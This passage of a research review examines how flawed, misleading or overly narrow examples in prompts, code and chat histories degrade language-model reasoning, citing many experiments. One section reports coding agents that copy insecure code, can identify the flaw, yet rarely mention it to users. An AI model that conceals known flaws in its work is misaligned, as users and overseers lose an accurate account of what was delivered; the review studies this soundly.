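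The reading therefore explains some of the copying but omits at least two other factors, how well the model knows the task and how many flawed examples it sees. A cleaner test would keep the model, the task and the number of errors the same, and vary only whether the errors are all the same kind. In base 9 addition, for instance, the examples in one prompt could all omit the carry, while those in another could each contain a different error.

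Yang and colleagues also found that the probability the models gave to each word they wrote fluctuated more after flawed demonstrations than after sound ones. They interpret this as a sign that the models had detected the bad reasoning, but it could equally mean that the text was unusual. Either way, users learn nothing from the fluctuation because it stays inside the model.

### Labelling wrong reasoning as wrong

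In all these experiments, the prompt presents the flawed rationales as good ones. Other researchers have deliberately put wrong reasoning into prompts and labeled it as wrong. Writing such a prompt requires already knowing which reasoning is bad, so this work doesn't settle what to do about an unexplained step, but it does show whether a model can read a flawed example without imitating it.

In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Chia, Chen and colleagues gave each demonstration a correct explanation followed by one headed "Wrong Explanation". A program made the wrong explanation by shuffling the numbers and equations in the correct one. In one example, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the correct working ends in 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. The shuffled version has him writing 624 pages to each friend every week and 12 pages a year.

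Chia and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with four demonstrations. Adding the labelled mistakes raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 69.2% to 79.0%, and on Bamboogle, a set of factual questions that take two steps to answer, from 40.8% to 56.8%. The kind of mistake made little difference. Accuracy on GSM8K was 80.2% with wrong explanations that took their wording from an unrelated problem, and 76.0% with explanations that had faulty logic. Irrelevant wording had lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy by almost 16 points when it was unlabelled and appeared without a correct explanation. The whole difference cannot be attributed to the label, because the two experiments used different models and Chia and colleagues also supplied the right explanation.

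Some of the gains may also come from a weak baseline. On three of the seven datasets, correct rationales alone did worse than no rationales. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, GPT-3.5 scored 69.3% with answers only, 67.2% with correct rationales and 81.6% when labelled mistakes were added. Something about the prompt with only correct rationales evidently held the model back, and the longer prompt may have fixed it for reasons unrelated to learning from errors.

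*A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024) added explanations of the errors to the wrong solutions in its demonstrations. In one, Jane visits a bookshop on the 16th of every month, starting in October 2009, and today is her fifth visit. The solution labelled wrong gives March 2010, with a note that it miscounted the months, and the correct solution gives February. The paper tested this on five sets of problems with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Pro and DeepSeek 67B, all models from 2023 and 2024.

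Cui and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with mistakes that were not explained. It averaged 73.8% over the five sets with correct solutions only, 74.8% with unexplained mistakes added, and 76.8% with explained ones. On the date problems, the unexplained mistakes lowered accuracy slightly. The stronger GPT-4o mini gained only about 1 point on average even with explanations. These differences are small next to the effect of other choices. When they changed the example questions for one of the tasks, GPT-4o mini's score without any wrong solutions rose from 91.1% to 99.3%.

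They concentrated on steps because of a result from a simplified mathematical model. They trained a one-layer network on demonstrations with an input, an intermediate value and a final value, and then added random errors. Errors in the final values barely affected its predictions, while errors in the inputs or intermediate values made them much worse. Real tasks may behave differently. In the coin problems of Yang and colleagues, false answers did far more damage than false rationales.

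Researchers also disagree about whether the explanation is needed. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested seven models on four mathematics datasets. The wrong answers in their prompts were real errors by older models, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations. On average, the models did better when they saw only the labelled wrong and right answers than when they also saw an explanation of the error. Llama 3 70B solved 91.8% of GSM8K problems after correct examples, 92.8% after explained mistakes and 93.3% after unexplained ones. A capable model may find the error by comparing the two answers, in which case a machine-written explanation adds length and perhaps new mistakes.

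The averages include some losses. Command R, a smaller model, solved 63.1% of GSM8K problems after correct examples and 60.5% after examples with unexplained mistakes, although it became much better at repairing wrong answers (31.1% against 17.2%). Llama 3 became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on two of the four datasets, and on one of them its score fell from 66.6 to 56.6 out of 100. Seeing labelled mistakes in a prompt doesn't always make a model better at judging reasoning, and a model has to judge reasoning before it can flag a bad step.

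### Checking the explanation

*FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters if a prompt's criticism of a reasoning step is wrong, using 11 models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The method collects a model's errors on practice problems, groups similar ones, and has a person explain a typical error from each group. The person rewrites the explanation until the model, after reading it, gets that problem right. Another model then condenses the 4 to 11 explanations into a short piece of advice, which goes at the top of every new prompt.

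The researchers compared this with unchecked explanations from GPT-4o mini and with correct solutions without explanations. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with asking the model to reason step by step without the advice.

| Dataset | Checked explanations | Unchecked explanations | Solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterBench (counterfactual questions) | +8.66 | −2.49 | +0.34 |
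| GSM8K | +1.55 | −8.31 | −2.11 |
| ReasonIF (instructions about how to reason) | +11.99 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The checked explanations raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points over the three datasets (the paper gives 8.95, which doesn't match its own figures), and the unchecked ones lowered it. But people wrote the checked explanations and a small model wrote the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. "Checked" means only that the explanation led the model to the right answer, not that it was true. Condensing the advice also mattered, since accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.96 points when the researchers pasted in the same checked explanations at full length.

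For the shipping quotes, this is a reason to be careful with confident corrections. A user might tell the model that the 2 kg are a mistake without having asked the clerk. The model would then have good reason to quote 30 euros, even if the firm does charge for packaging.

Zhou and colleagues tried to repair flawed rationales using a single clean demonstration. They show the model the clean demonstration and a flawed one, tell it that the second explanation contains distractions, and ask for a corrected version. They keep only the rewrites that still reach the original answer, build several new prompts from them, and take a vote among the resulting answers. On base-9 problems with inaccurate steps in the examples, this raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 13.1% to 53.7%. Adding the clean demonstration to the flawed ones gave 33.2%, and asking the model to correct its own answers without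 the clean demonstration gave 14.8%.

The repair works because the answers in NoRa are right, so the method can reject any rewrite that changes the answer. The same check would preserve a clerk's mistake. A rewrite that left out the extra 2 kg would arrive at 18 euros instead of 24, so the method would discard it.

### What has changed since 2022

The original results came from models that gained a great deal from demonstrations, and many newer models do not. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested several model families released up to 2024 on mathematics problems. Most of the stronger models did no better with correct worked examples than with a plain request to reason step by step. Examples had looked useful in earlier comparisons partly because of a scoring error. The scoring program took the last number in the reply as the answer, but models without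 examples put their answer in a marked box. Older models such as Llama 2 7B still reasoned better with examples after the scoring was corrected.

They then damaged the demonstrations for three Qwen2.5 models by replacing half the text with "XXX", replacing all of it, or shuffling the words. In most cases accuracy hardly changed, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half the text missing. This agrees with Flan-PaLM's results from three years earlier. The test is mild, though, because gibberish contains no wrong method for a model to follow, so the results don't show that Qwen2.5 would resist a consistent and plausible error. Yang and colleagues measured losses with 40 flawed demonstrations in models of the same generation, which suggests that such demonstrations can reduce accuracy even on familiar arithmetic.

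None of these experiments gave corrupted rationales to a reasoning model, and the newest models they tested are from 2025. A reasoning model might catch more bad steps before it answers, but *From Harm to Help* reports that such models can lose accuracy even when the worked examples are correct.

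## When correct worked examples mislead

Worked examples can mislead a model even when every line in them is true. For example, a clerk's quotes for shipping two orders might each include 2 kg for a crate. Both quotes are correct, but a model that copies the extra 2 kg when quoting for a parcel in a paper bag overcharges the customer. Checking that each step in the examples is correct doesn't prevent this, because the model also has to work out whether the steps apply to the new parcel.

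### Bets judged by their results

The best-known case comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners among 99 entries. One of them, *hindsight neglect*, asks whether somebody was right to take a bet. Each prompt has ten solved examples and a new question. Two of the examples and the question from one prompt are:

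| | The bet | What happened | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | Lost $900 | No |
| Example | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | Won $250 | Yes |
| New question | 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | Won $5 | ? |

The right answer is no. The *expected value* of a bet is its average result over many repetitions, which here is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70 dollars. The player made a bad decision and got lucky. But in all ten examples, the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so the examples fit the rule "yes if the player won" just as well as the intended rule. A model that learns the wrong rule answers yes.

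Human annotators agreed with the intended answer on every item in the sample they checked. Small models performed at about chance, and accuracy fell below that once training used about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a thirtieth of the amount used to train the largest GPT-3. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models could follow neither rule, while larger ones were capable enough to learn the wrong one. The decline was strong in the models from DeepMind and Anthropic.

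Accuracy recovered in even larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM. Accuracy was 46.7% with 1 billion parameters, 20.0% with 8 billion, 44.8% with 62 billion and 88.3% with 540 billion. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 reversed the downward trend on the same task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were mostly near-perfect on it.

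This trap has therefore stopped working on strong models, although the items have been public for years and newer models may have seen them in training. A capable model can also infer the intended rule from two hints in the task, the phrase "right decision" and the listed odds. The shipping quotes contain no such hint about crates.

As with the shipping quotes, more examples of the same kind would not have helped. A single example of a good bet that lost would have eliminated the wrong rule. Writing out the expected value in each example would also have shown which rule the author intended, but the prompts gave only answers.

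In another winning task, *repetitive algebra*, the order of the examples misleads models. A prompt shows nine equations with the solution 39, then one with the solution 35, and then asks for the solution to another equation, which is again 39. In the published item, this last equation repeats an earlier example with a different letter for the unknown. In several model families, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to answer 35, the solution to the most recent example, though GPT-4 was almost always right.

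### Examples of only one kind

Training on a narrow set of correct examples can teach the same sort of shortcut. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) used the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 5,760 questions built from six templates. In the first template, someone walks along the east shore of a lake and the model has to say where the lake is (west). In another, someone walks along the east shore of an island and the model has to say where the sea is (east).

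After training on the first template alone, the model was almost perfect on the three others where the same rule works, but it got every question about islands wrong, each time giving the opposite of the right direction. Every training example was correct, but none showed that the rule depends on which side of the shore the water is on.

Andreakis and colleagues also put examples in the prompt without any training. With 16 correct examples from the lake template, accuracy on the other five templates fell from 7.35% to 3.75%. The researchers attribute the drop to the same shortcut, but a model that followed the lake rule would be right on three of those five templates, about 60% of the questions. The model was already doing worse than random guessing (12.5%), largely because it repeated directions from the question, and the examples must have made it worse in some other way. With 400 examples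 it reached 12.79%, but it answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions. These results are weak evidence that narrow prompts teach a shortcut, although the experiment is good evidence that narrow training does.

### Correct and useful

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, give the distinction a formal definition. An example consists of an input *x* and an answer *y*. If *g* is the rule that gives the right answer for every input, the example is correct when

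*y* = *g*(*x*)

This can be checked by looking at the example alone. Its usefulness depends on what happens to the model's error rate when the example is removed:

usefulness = error rate without the example − error rate with it

If a model gets 10% of questions wrong with an example and 12% wrong without it, the example's usefulness is 2 percentage points. If removing the example lowers the error rate to 7%, its usefulness is −3 points, which means it does harm. An example's usefulness depends on the model, the other examples in the prompt and the questions that follow, so a correct example can be useful for one set of questions and harmful for another.

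To separate the two properties, the researchers edited the inputs of correct examples while keeping the answers correct. In one test, models judged the sentiment of short reviews after seeing 32 examples. An edit might turn "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" into "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and change the label from positive to negative. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs, first on ordinary reviews and then on reviews edited in the same way.

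| Model | Ordinary reviews: no examples | Ordinary examples | Edited examples | Edited reviews: no examples | Ordinary examples | Edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 93.6% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
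| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Llama 2 7B's error rate on ordinary reviews was 3.6% without the 32 edited examples and 43.1% with them, so the usefulness formula gives the whole set −39.5 points. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negations leads the model to treat reversing the sentiment as part of the task. To check whether the model had simply lost track of the task, they replaced the example reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". Llama 2 7B still scored 85.6%.

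Qiu and colleagues emphasize the harm from edited examples, but the harm from ordinary, correct examples in the right half of the table is at least as striking. They cut Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on edited reviews by more than half, although they seemed harmless on ordinary reviews. Someone who tested a prompt only on typical questions would have missed this. Edited examples usually reversed this loss, but not in the smallest models. Qwen3.5 2B's accuracy fell from 58.2% with no examples to 39.2% with ordinary ones and 15.8% with edited ones.

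The effect of the edited examples also depended on their position, in ways that varied by model. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9% when the edited examples were in random positions and 58.1% when they were nearest the question. Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first. The number of misleading examples in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to their effect, because a model may give some of them much more weight than others.

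For logic problems from ProverQA, the researchers used eight examples with written reasoning. They added distracting facts to the example problems and shuffled the premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. When all eight examples were edited, no model lost a full point on the easy problems, and several gained slightly. Losses appeared on problems that take more steps. On the hard ones, Qwen2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above the 56.5% it scored without examples. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its score without examples. Qwen3.5 27B lost half a point.

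Results on arithmetic word problems were similar for the weakest model. The edits added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. On the more complex problems, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger Llama 2 models lost no accuracy. Size was not a complete protection, however, because the 70-billion-parameter model lost about 6 points on the simple problems.

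All of these edits had little effect on the largest recent models, even though the researchers had switched off Qwen3.5's reasoning mode. But the edits were mild and the tasks were familiar. The ability to judge film reviews would not help a model with an unfamiliar task, such as deciding whether a parcel needs a crate.

### Copying from a similar problem

An example that closely resembles the new question can lead a model to carry over details that belong only to the example. People often choose such examples because they assume these help most. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case from Llama 3 8B. Mary has 6 jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and a pan holds 12 cupcakes. How many pans should she bake?

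The answer is 48 / 12 = 4. With no example, the model calculated 4 but then changed its answer to 5. After a correct example about the budget for a bicycle, it answered 4. After another correct example, in which Jenn saves for a bicycle with 5 jars that each hold 160 quarters, it wrote that Mary has 6 × 160 = 960 sprinkles and ended with 10 pans. Both problems mention jars, but the 160 belongs only to Jenn's.

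Outright copying of this kind was uncommon. The researchers read 180 wrong answers from cases where examples had influenced the model, and 17 contained information copied from the example. They estimate that examples distracted the model in about 60% of the cases, mostly in less visible ways, such as by causing a wrong calculation. That estimate is less certain than the count of copied facts because it comes from tracing which words most affected the output.

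Worked examples can lower accuracy even in reasoning models, which have time to notice that two problems differ. *From Harm to Help* tested five such models, three from the Qwen3 family and two that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. For each new problem, a search program picked the most similar ones from a collection of 114,000 and put their high-quality solutions in the prompt. On the 2025 AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%.

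Two of the models had been trained on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, which also generated the examples, so an unfamiliar style does not explain the losses. Length may explain some of them. The example solutions for the AIME averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the longest had nearly 14,000, so three examples could put a great deal of text before the question. The experiment did not test equally long but unrelated text, which would have shown how much of the harm came from the content.

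The individual errors do suggest that content matters. In one example, the task was to use the digits 1 to 8 to form two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem also used the digits 1 to 8 but was about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model reused the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must both add up to 18.

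The researchers present this step as a misapplied trick, but its conclusion is true. A number is divisible by 11 if the sums of its odd-position and even-position digits are equal or differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which rules out 11. A difference of 22 would require four different digits that add up to 7, but the smallest possible total is 10. Both sums are therefore 18. However, the model copied 18 from the example instead of deriving it from divisibility by 11, and it ignored the requirement that the last digit be even. Someone who checked only whether each line was true would have accepted the copied step and might have missed what the model left out.

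In another case, the model failed to transfer a method that would have worked. The example turned a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden pairs. The new problem had 16 chairs, and no one could have neighbours on both sides, so the same method should have produced a list of forbidden triples. The model skipped the list and forbade any two people from sitting next to each other, which was stricter than the problem required.

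### Extracting the method first

*From Harm to Help* proposes a remedy called *insight-to-solve*, which separates learning from an example from solving the new problem:

1. The model reads the example's question and the new question, without the example's solution, and writes down how they resemble each other and how they differ.
2. It reads the example's solution together with this comparison and extracts the techniques that should carry over.
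3. It solves the new problem using those techniques, with the example's solution removed from the prompt.

The model can still see the example's question in the last step, so it could borrow a number from it, but it can no longer copy the working. In a longer version of the method, the model then looks for errors in its reasoning and revises it over several rounds. The table compares both versions on the AIME with solving each problem 32 times without examples and taking the most common answer.

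| Model | No examples | Insight-to-solve | With revision | Vote among 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

Examples that had lowered accuracy when pasted in whole were now associated with higher scores than using no examples. The score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34.0% to 48.0%. The gains on GPQA were smaller, at 0.1 to 2.0 points for the basic version in the three models above.

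Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra computation rather than the examples. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% by criticizing and revising its own answers without any example, which is better than basic insight-to-solve. The vote among 32 attempts also beat the longer version for all three models on the AIME, but for only one on GPQA. The method did beat a vote among three attempts, which is the fairer comparison for the basic version because the model processes the question three times in both.

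The researchers also tried a simpler fix. They let a model write its reasoning with the example in view, then removed the example before the model answered. The model did better than when the example stayed in view throughout, but worse than when it never saw the example, so some of the harm evidently occurred during the reasoning.

For the shipping quotes, the first step of insight-to-solve is the most promising. It has the model write down how the orders differ before it sees any working. If the orders list their packaging, the model may notice that the new parcel has no crate. If they don't, it will find only different weights and prices, and "add 2 kg" will look like a technique that also applies to the new parcel.

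### Leaving the examples out

A simpler response is to give a strong model no examples. After correcting the scoring, Cheng and colleagues found that most strong models gained nothing from worked examples in mathematics. They also tested whether choosing the examples better would help, using several selection methods, including ones that favour similar, varied or complex problems. On GSM8K, the best methods beat a prompt without examples by about 0.2 points. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, nearly all the methods did worse than using no examples. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or the large model Qwen2.5-Max made better examples than the traditional ones, but they rarely beat having none.

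Some very small newer models still benefited from worked examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the other newer models no longer need to be shown step-by-step reasoning because they saw so much of it in training.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to strong models largely ignoring examples, which seems to contradict the copying in *From Harm to Help*. But the two studies used different models and problems. Cheng and colleagues tested ordinary chat models on problems that the stronger ones could mostly solve, so those models may have had little need to borrow steps. The AIME problems in *From Harm to Help* were much harder for its reasoning models, which may have made them more likely to copy a similar-looking solution. Some of the evidence that models ignore examples is also thin. The maps of which words a model attends to come from one model working on a single randomly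 chosen problem.

*From Harm to Help* reports that DeepSeek was concerned that the usual worked examples could lower R1's scores and tested the model without them. According to the paper, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommended avoiding chain-of-thought prompts as of August 2025. This advice doesn't rule out all examples, since an example can show a format or a house rule without any reasoning.

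Examples can also correct a reasoning model. In one task used by Gema and colleagues, models had to predict grades from several pieces of information, some misleading. Without examples, longer reasoning led some models away from a sensible first guess and towards factors that sounded plausible but predicted little. A few solved cases largely fixed this by showing which factors went with high grades, which the models could not have worked out from general knowledge.

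The packaging charge is also a fact about particular cases, so a model cannot learn of it without seeing the clerk's quotes. The user would do better to keep the quotes, add one for a parcel that went out in a paper bag, and list the packaging in all three. Like an example of a good bet that lost, the extra quote would distinguish between two rules that both fit the original examples.

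## Mistakes already present in a conversation or a codebase

Much of what a model reads before it answers was not meant as an example, but a model that learns from its prompt may treat it as one. A programmer who asks for a new function supplies the file it belongs in, along with any bugs in that file. In a long conversation, the model rereads its own earlier answers before writing the next one.

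### Buggy code

Chen and colleagues (2021) made one of the earliest measurements of how bugs in a prompt affect the code a model writes, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex. They used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests, and for 30 of them they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count. Before each new problem, they placed three solved problems whose solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap grew with model size. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

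Chen and colleagues called this an alignment failure rather than a lack of skill. They defined a model as *misaligned* if it gives the user a worse output even though it could produce a better one and can tell which the user wants. Codex's better results after correct solutions showed that it could write better code. For the other half of the definition, they assumed that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognize the instruction to write correct code. They thought it unlikely that buggy code had confused the model by being unfamiliar, since the public code Codex learned from is full of such bugs.

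Chen and colleagues' explanation was that Codex had learned to predict how a file continues, and a file with bugs usually continues with more bugs. They expected the problem to persist or get worse as models grew, because larger models are better at prediction.

The three solved problems in this experiment still resemble demonstrations. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug in the unfinished program itself. Each of its 1,896 test cases is a correct solution with one operator reversed, such as a plus changed to a minus, and the code cut off somewhere after that change. A model that only adds lines at the end has to work around the mistake, and the paper reports that code models fail to do this.

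### Coding agents in 2026

Much stronger models still copy flaws from existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which explore a project, edit its files and run programs by themselves. The agents had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, at places where a known memory error had once occurred. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check, such as a check that an index is within bounds, in only one of them.

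All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code lacked the check. The difference averaged 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. These figures combine the harm from bad code with the help from good code, because the projects had no version without similar code.

A second experiment separated the two. Agents built 96 web applications, either alone or next to finished applications that the new one did not depend on. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with working alone, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The effects were probably smaller because the agents did not need to consult the neighbours. Neighbours with flaws that could not occur in the new application made no consistent difference, which suggests that the agents copied particular patterns and did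 not just become careless.

Instructions changed the size of the effect in the C and C++ projects but did not remove it. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminding them to write secure code, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the web applications, the warning about existing bugs also reduced the benefit of having secure code nearby. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code, whether or not it was secure.

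The agents could often recognize the flaws they had copied. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether their insecure code contained any bugs, the agents named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similarly flawed code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence by itself, but these explanations match the experimental results.

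The agents rarely warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its insecure solutions and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. These agents meet more of Chen and colleagues' definition than Codex did, because they could both write the secure version and identify the flaw in the insecure one. The experiment included no small models, so it doesn't show whether the problem has grown with model size.

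### Wrong answers earlier in a conversation

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in chats with ten models. In some chats, the user added a wrong guess to the question ("I think the correct answer is…"). In others, the chat history showed the assistant answering the same question wrongly one or more times, and the user asked it again without comment.

On 43 problems about shapes in space, accuracy changed as follows:

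| Model | No planted answer | Two wrong answers by the assistant | Wrong guess by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The paper summarizes these results as a 38% drop, which is an average of relative losses that varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost more than 60% of its accuracy after the assistant's wrong answers, while Claude lost 6%. The researchers also limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

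The matching figure for programming is a 40% drop, but for each model, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems that it had failed on its first attempt. The models were therefore already unreliable on these problems, and a low starting score makes even a small loss look large in relative terms.

They also conclude that being good at a problem gives a model little protection against a planted error. This fits GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on problems with a planted error barely correlated with its accuracy on the same problems without one (0.13 to 0.22). It fits the other two large models less well, since their correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, so they tended to keep solving the problems they were good at.

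Repetition made the planted errors more harmful. Nam and colleagues tested this on three small models with six sets of multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 4B averaged 65.1% accuracy with no planted errors, 58.8% after one and 49.3% after five. Gemma 2 2B fell from 41.2% to 24.2% after one and 15.7% after five.

Much of this was copying, not just confusion. Each GPQA Diamond question has four options, so a model that picks at random among the three wrong ones will choose the planted one a third of the time. After two planted repetitions, the planted option made up 45% to 87% of wrong choices in the seven open-weight models. After ten, it made up at least 75% in every model and 99% in one. The researchers had picked the planted options at random, so the models were not just repeating mistakes they would have made anyway.

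On controversial questions, the models normally switched sides in less than 5% of their answers. They switched in 18% when the user expressed the opposite view, and in 28% when that view appeared as the assistant's earlier answer. An earlier answer can also affect the answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes placing a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn and measuring how this shifts its next answer, although the model isn't told to be consistent.

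Nam and colleagues also supplied odd but workable solutions to five programming problems. One problem asks whether a single swap can put the letters a, b and c in order, and the supplied program lists all six arrangements with their answers. When the solutions appeared as Claude Sonnet 4.6's own earlier answers, the model wrote the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the five problems.

Another supplied program, as printed in the paper, calls one of its own functions by the wrong name. Claude's version kept the program's unusual method, which worked, but corrected the name without noting the change in a code comment.

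### Errors that lead to new errors

A wrong answer can also make a model more likely to make different mistakes later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

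If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *H* steps without an error is *p* to the power of *H*. The number of steps at which this chance falls to one half is

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

If accuracy stayed at 99% per step, a model would have about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Nearly all the models Sinha and colleagues tested were close to perfect on the first step, but even the best in the main test, Qwen3 32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy per step fell as the conversation went on.

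The cause could have been the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share of errors in them from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the measure captures only new mistakes.

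The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next step was. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It occurred even though the prompt began with a few correct worked examples.

Larger size solved the problem of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But their accuracy, like that of smaller models, fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

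When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they were about as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. The chat software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models start afresh each turn, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary models such as Gemma 3 still made more errors after a flawed history when asked to think step by step, although that test used reasoning histories written by a program.

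All five coding agents tested by Sun and colleagues used reasoning and still copied insecure code, so reasoning doesn't protect models in every setting. The tasks differ in how much the model needs the earlier text. A model can work out a running total from the words alone, without looking at its previous answers, but a coding agent has to read the existing code to find out how the project works.

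It is also hard to say how common self-conditioning is in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it, typically because the agent kept building on an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat an error because the task is too hard for it, whatever its history contains.

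### Repeating a call that just failed

An agent acts by writing *calls*, which are short commands to other software, such as a request to look up a contact. If a call fails, the software around the model usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt and asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that small models then became more likely to make the same call again, although the error message should make that less likely.

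Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and measured

corrective gain = log P(call before the failure) − log P(the same call after the failure)

The failure made every model more likely to make the same call again. On average, it multiplied the odds of each token in the call by about 2.8. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always chose their most likely next token, they made exactly the same call in an average of 19% of cases after the failure, compared with none before it. The rate after the failure ranged from 43% in the smallest model to zero in two of the larger ones.

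The model might have misunderstood the error message, or it might have copied the call simply because it was there. To test which, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." With this change, 83% of the increase in repetition remained, and that share must come from the presence of the call itself. Learning that the call had failed had only a small effect, making repetition slightly more likely in a simulated office and slightly less likely in a program-repair task. The models could therefore get some information from an error message, but copying outweighed it. More detailed messages, including ones that named the correct argument, made no measurable difference.

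Gumaan then let one model with 500 million parameters work on 24 office tasks and compared ways of handling a failed call.

| After a failed call | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Show the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Show a short description of the failure instead | 16% | 33% |
| Show both, but block the exact call | 8% | 42% |
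| Delete the failure from the prompt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failure worked worst because the model always chose its most likely next token, so it wrote the same call when given the same prompt. But in the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns helped, because the next turn always included a new word. Whether removing earlier text helps therefore depends on whether anything else in the prompt has changed.

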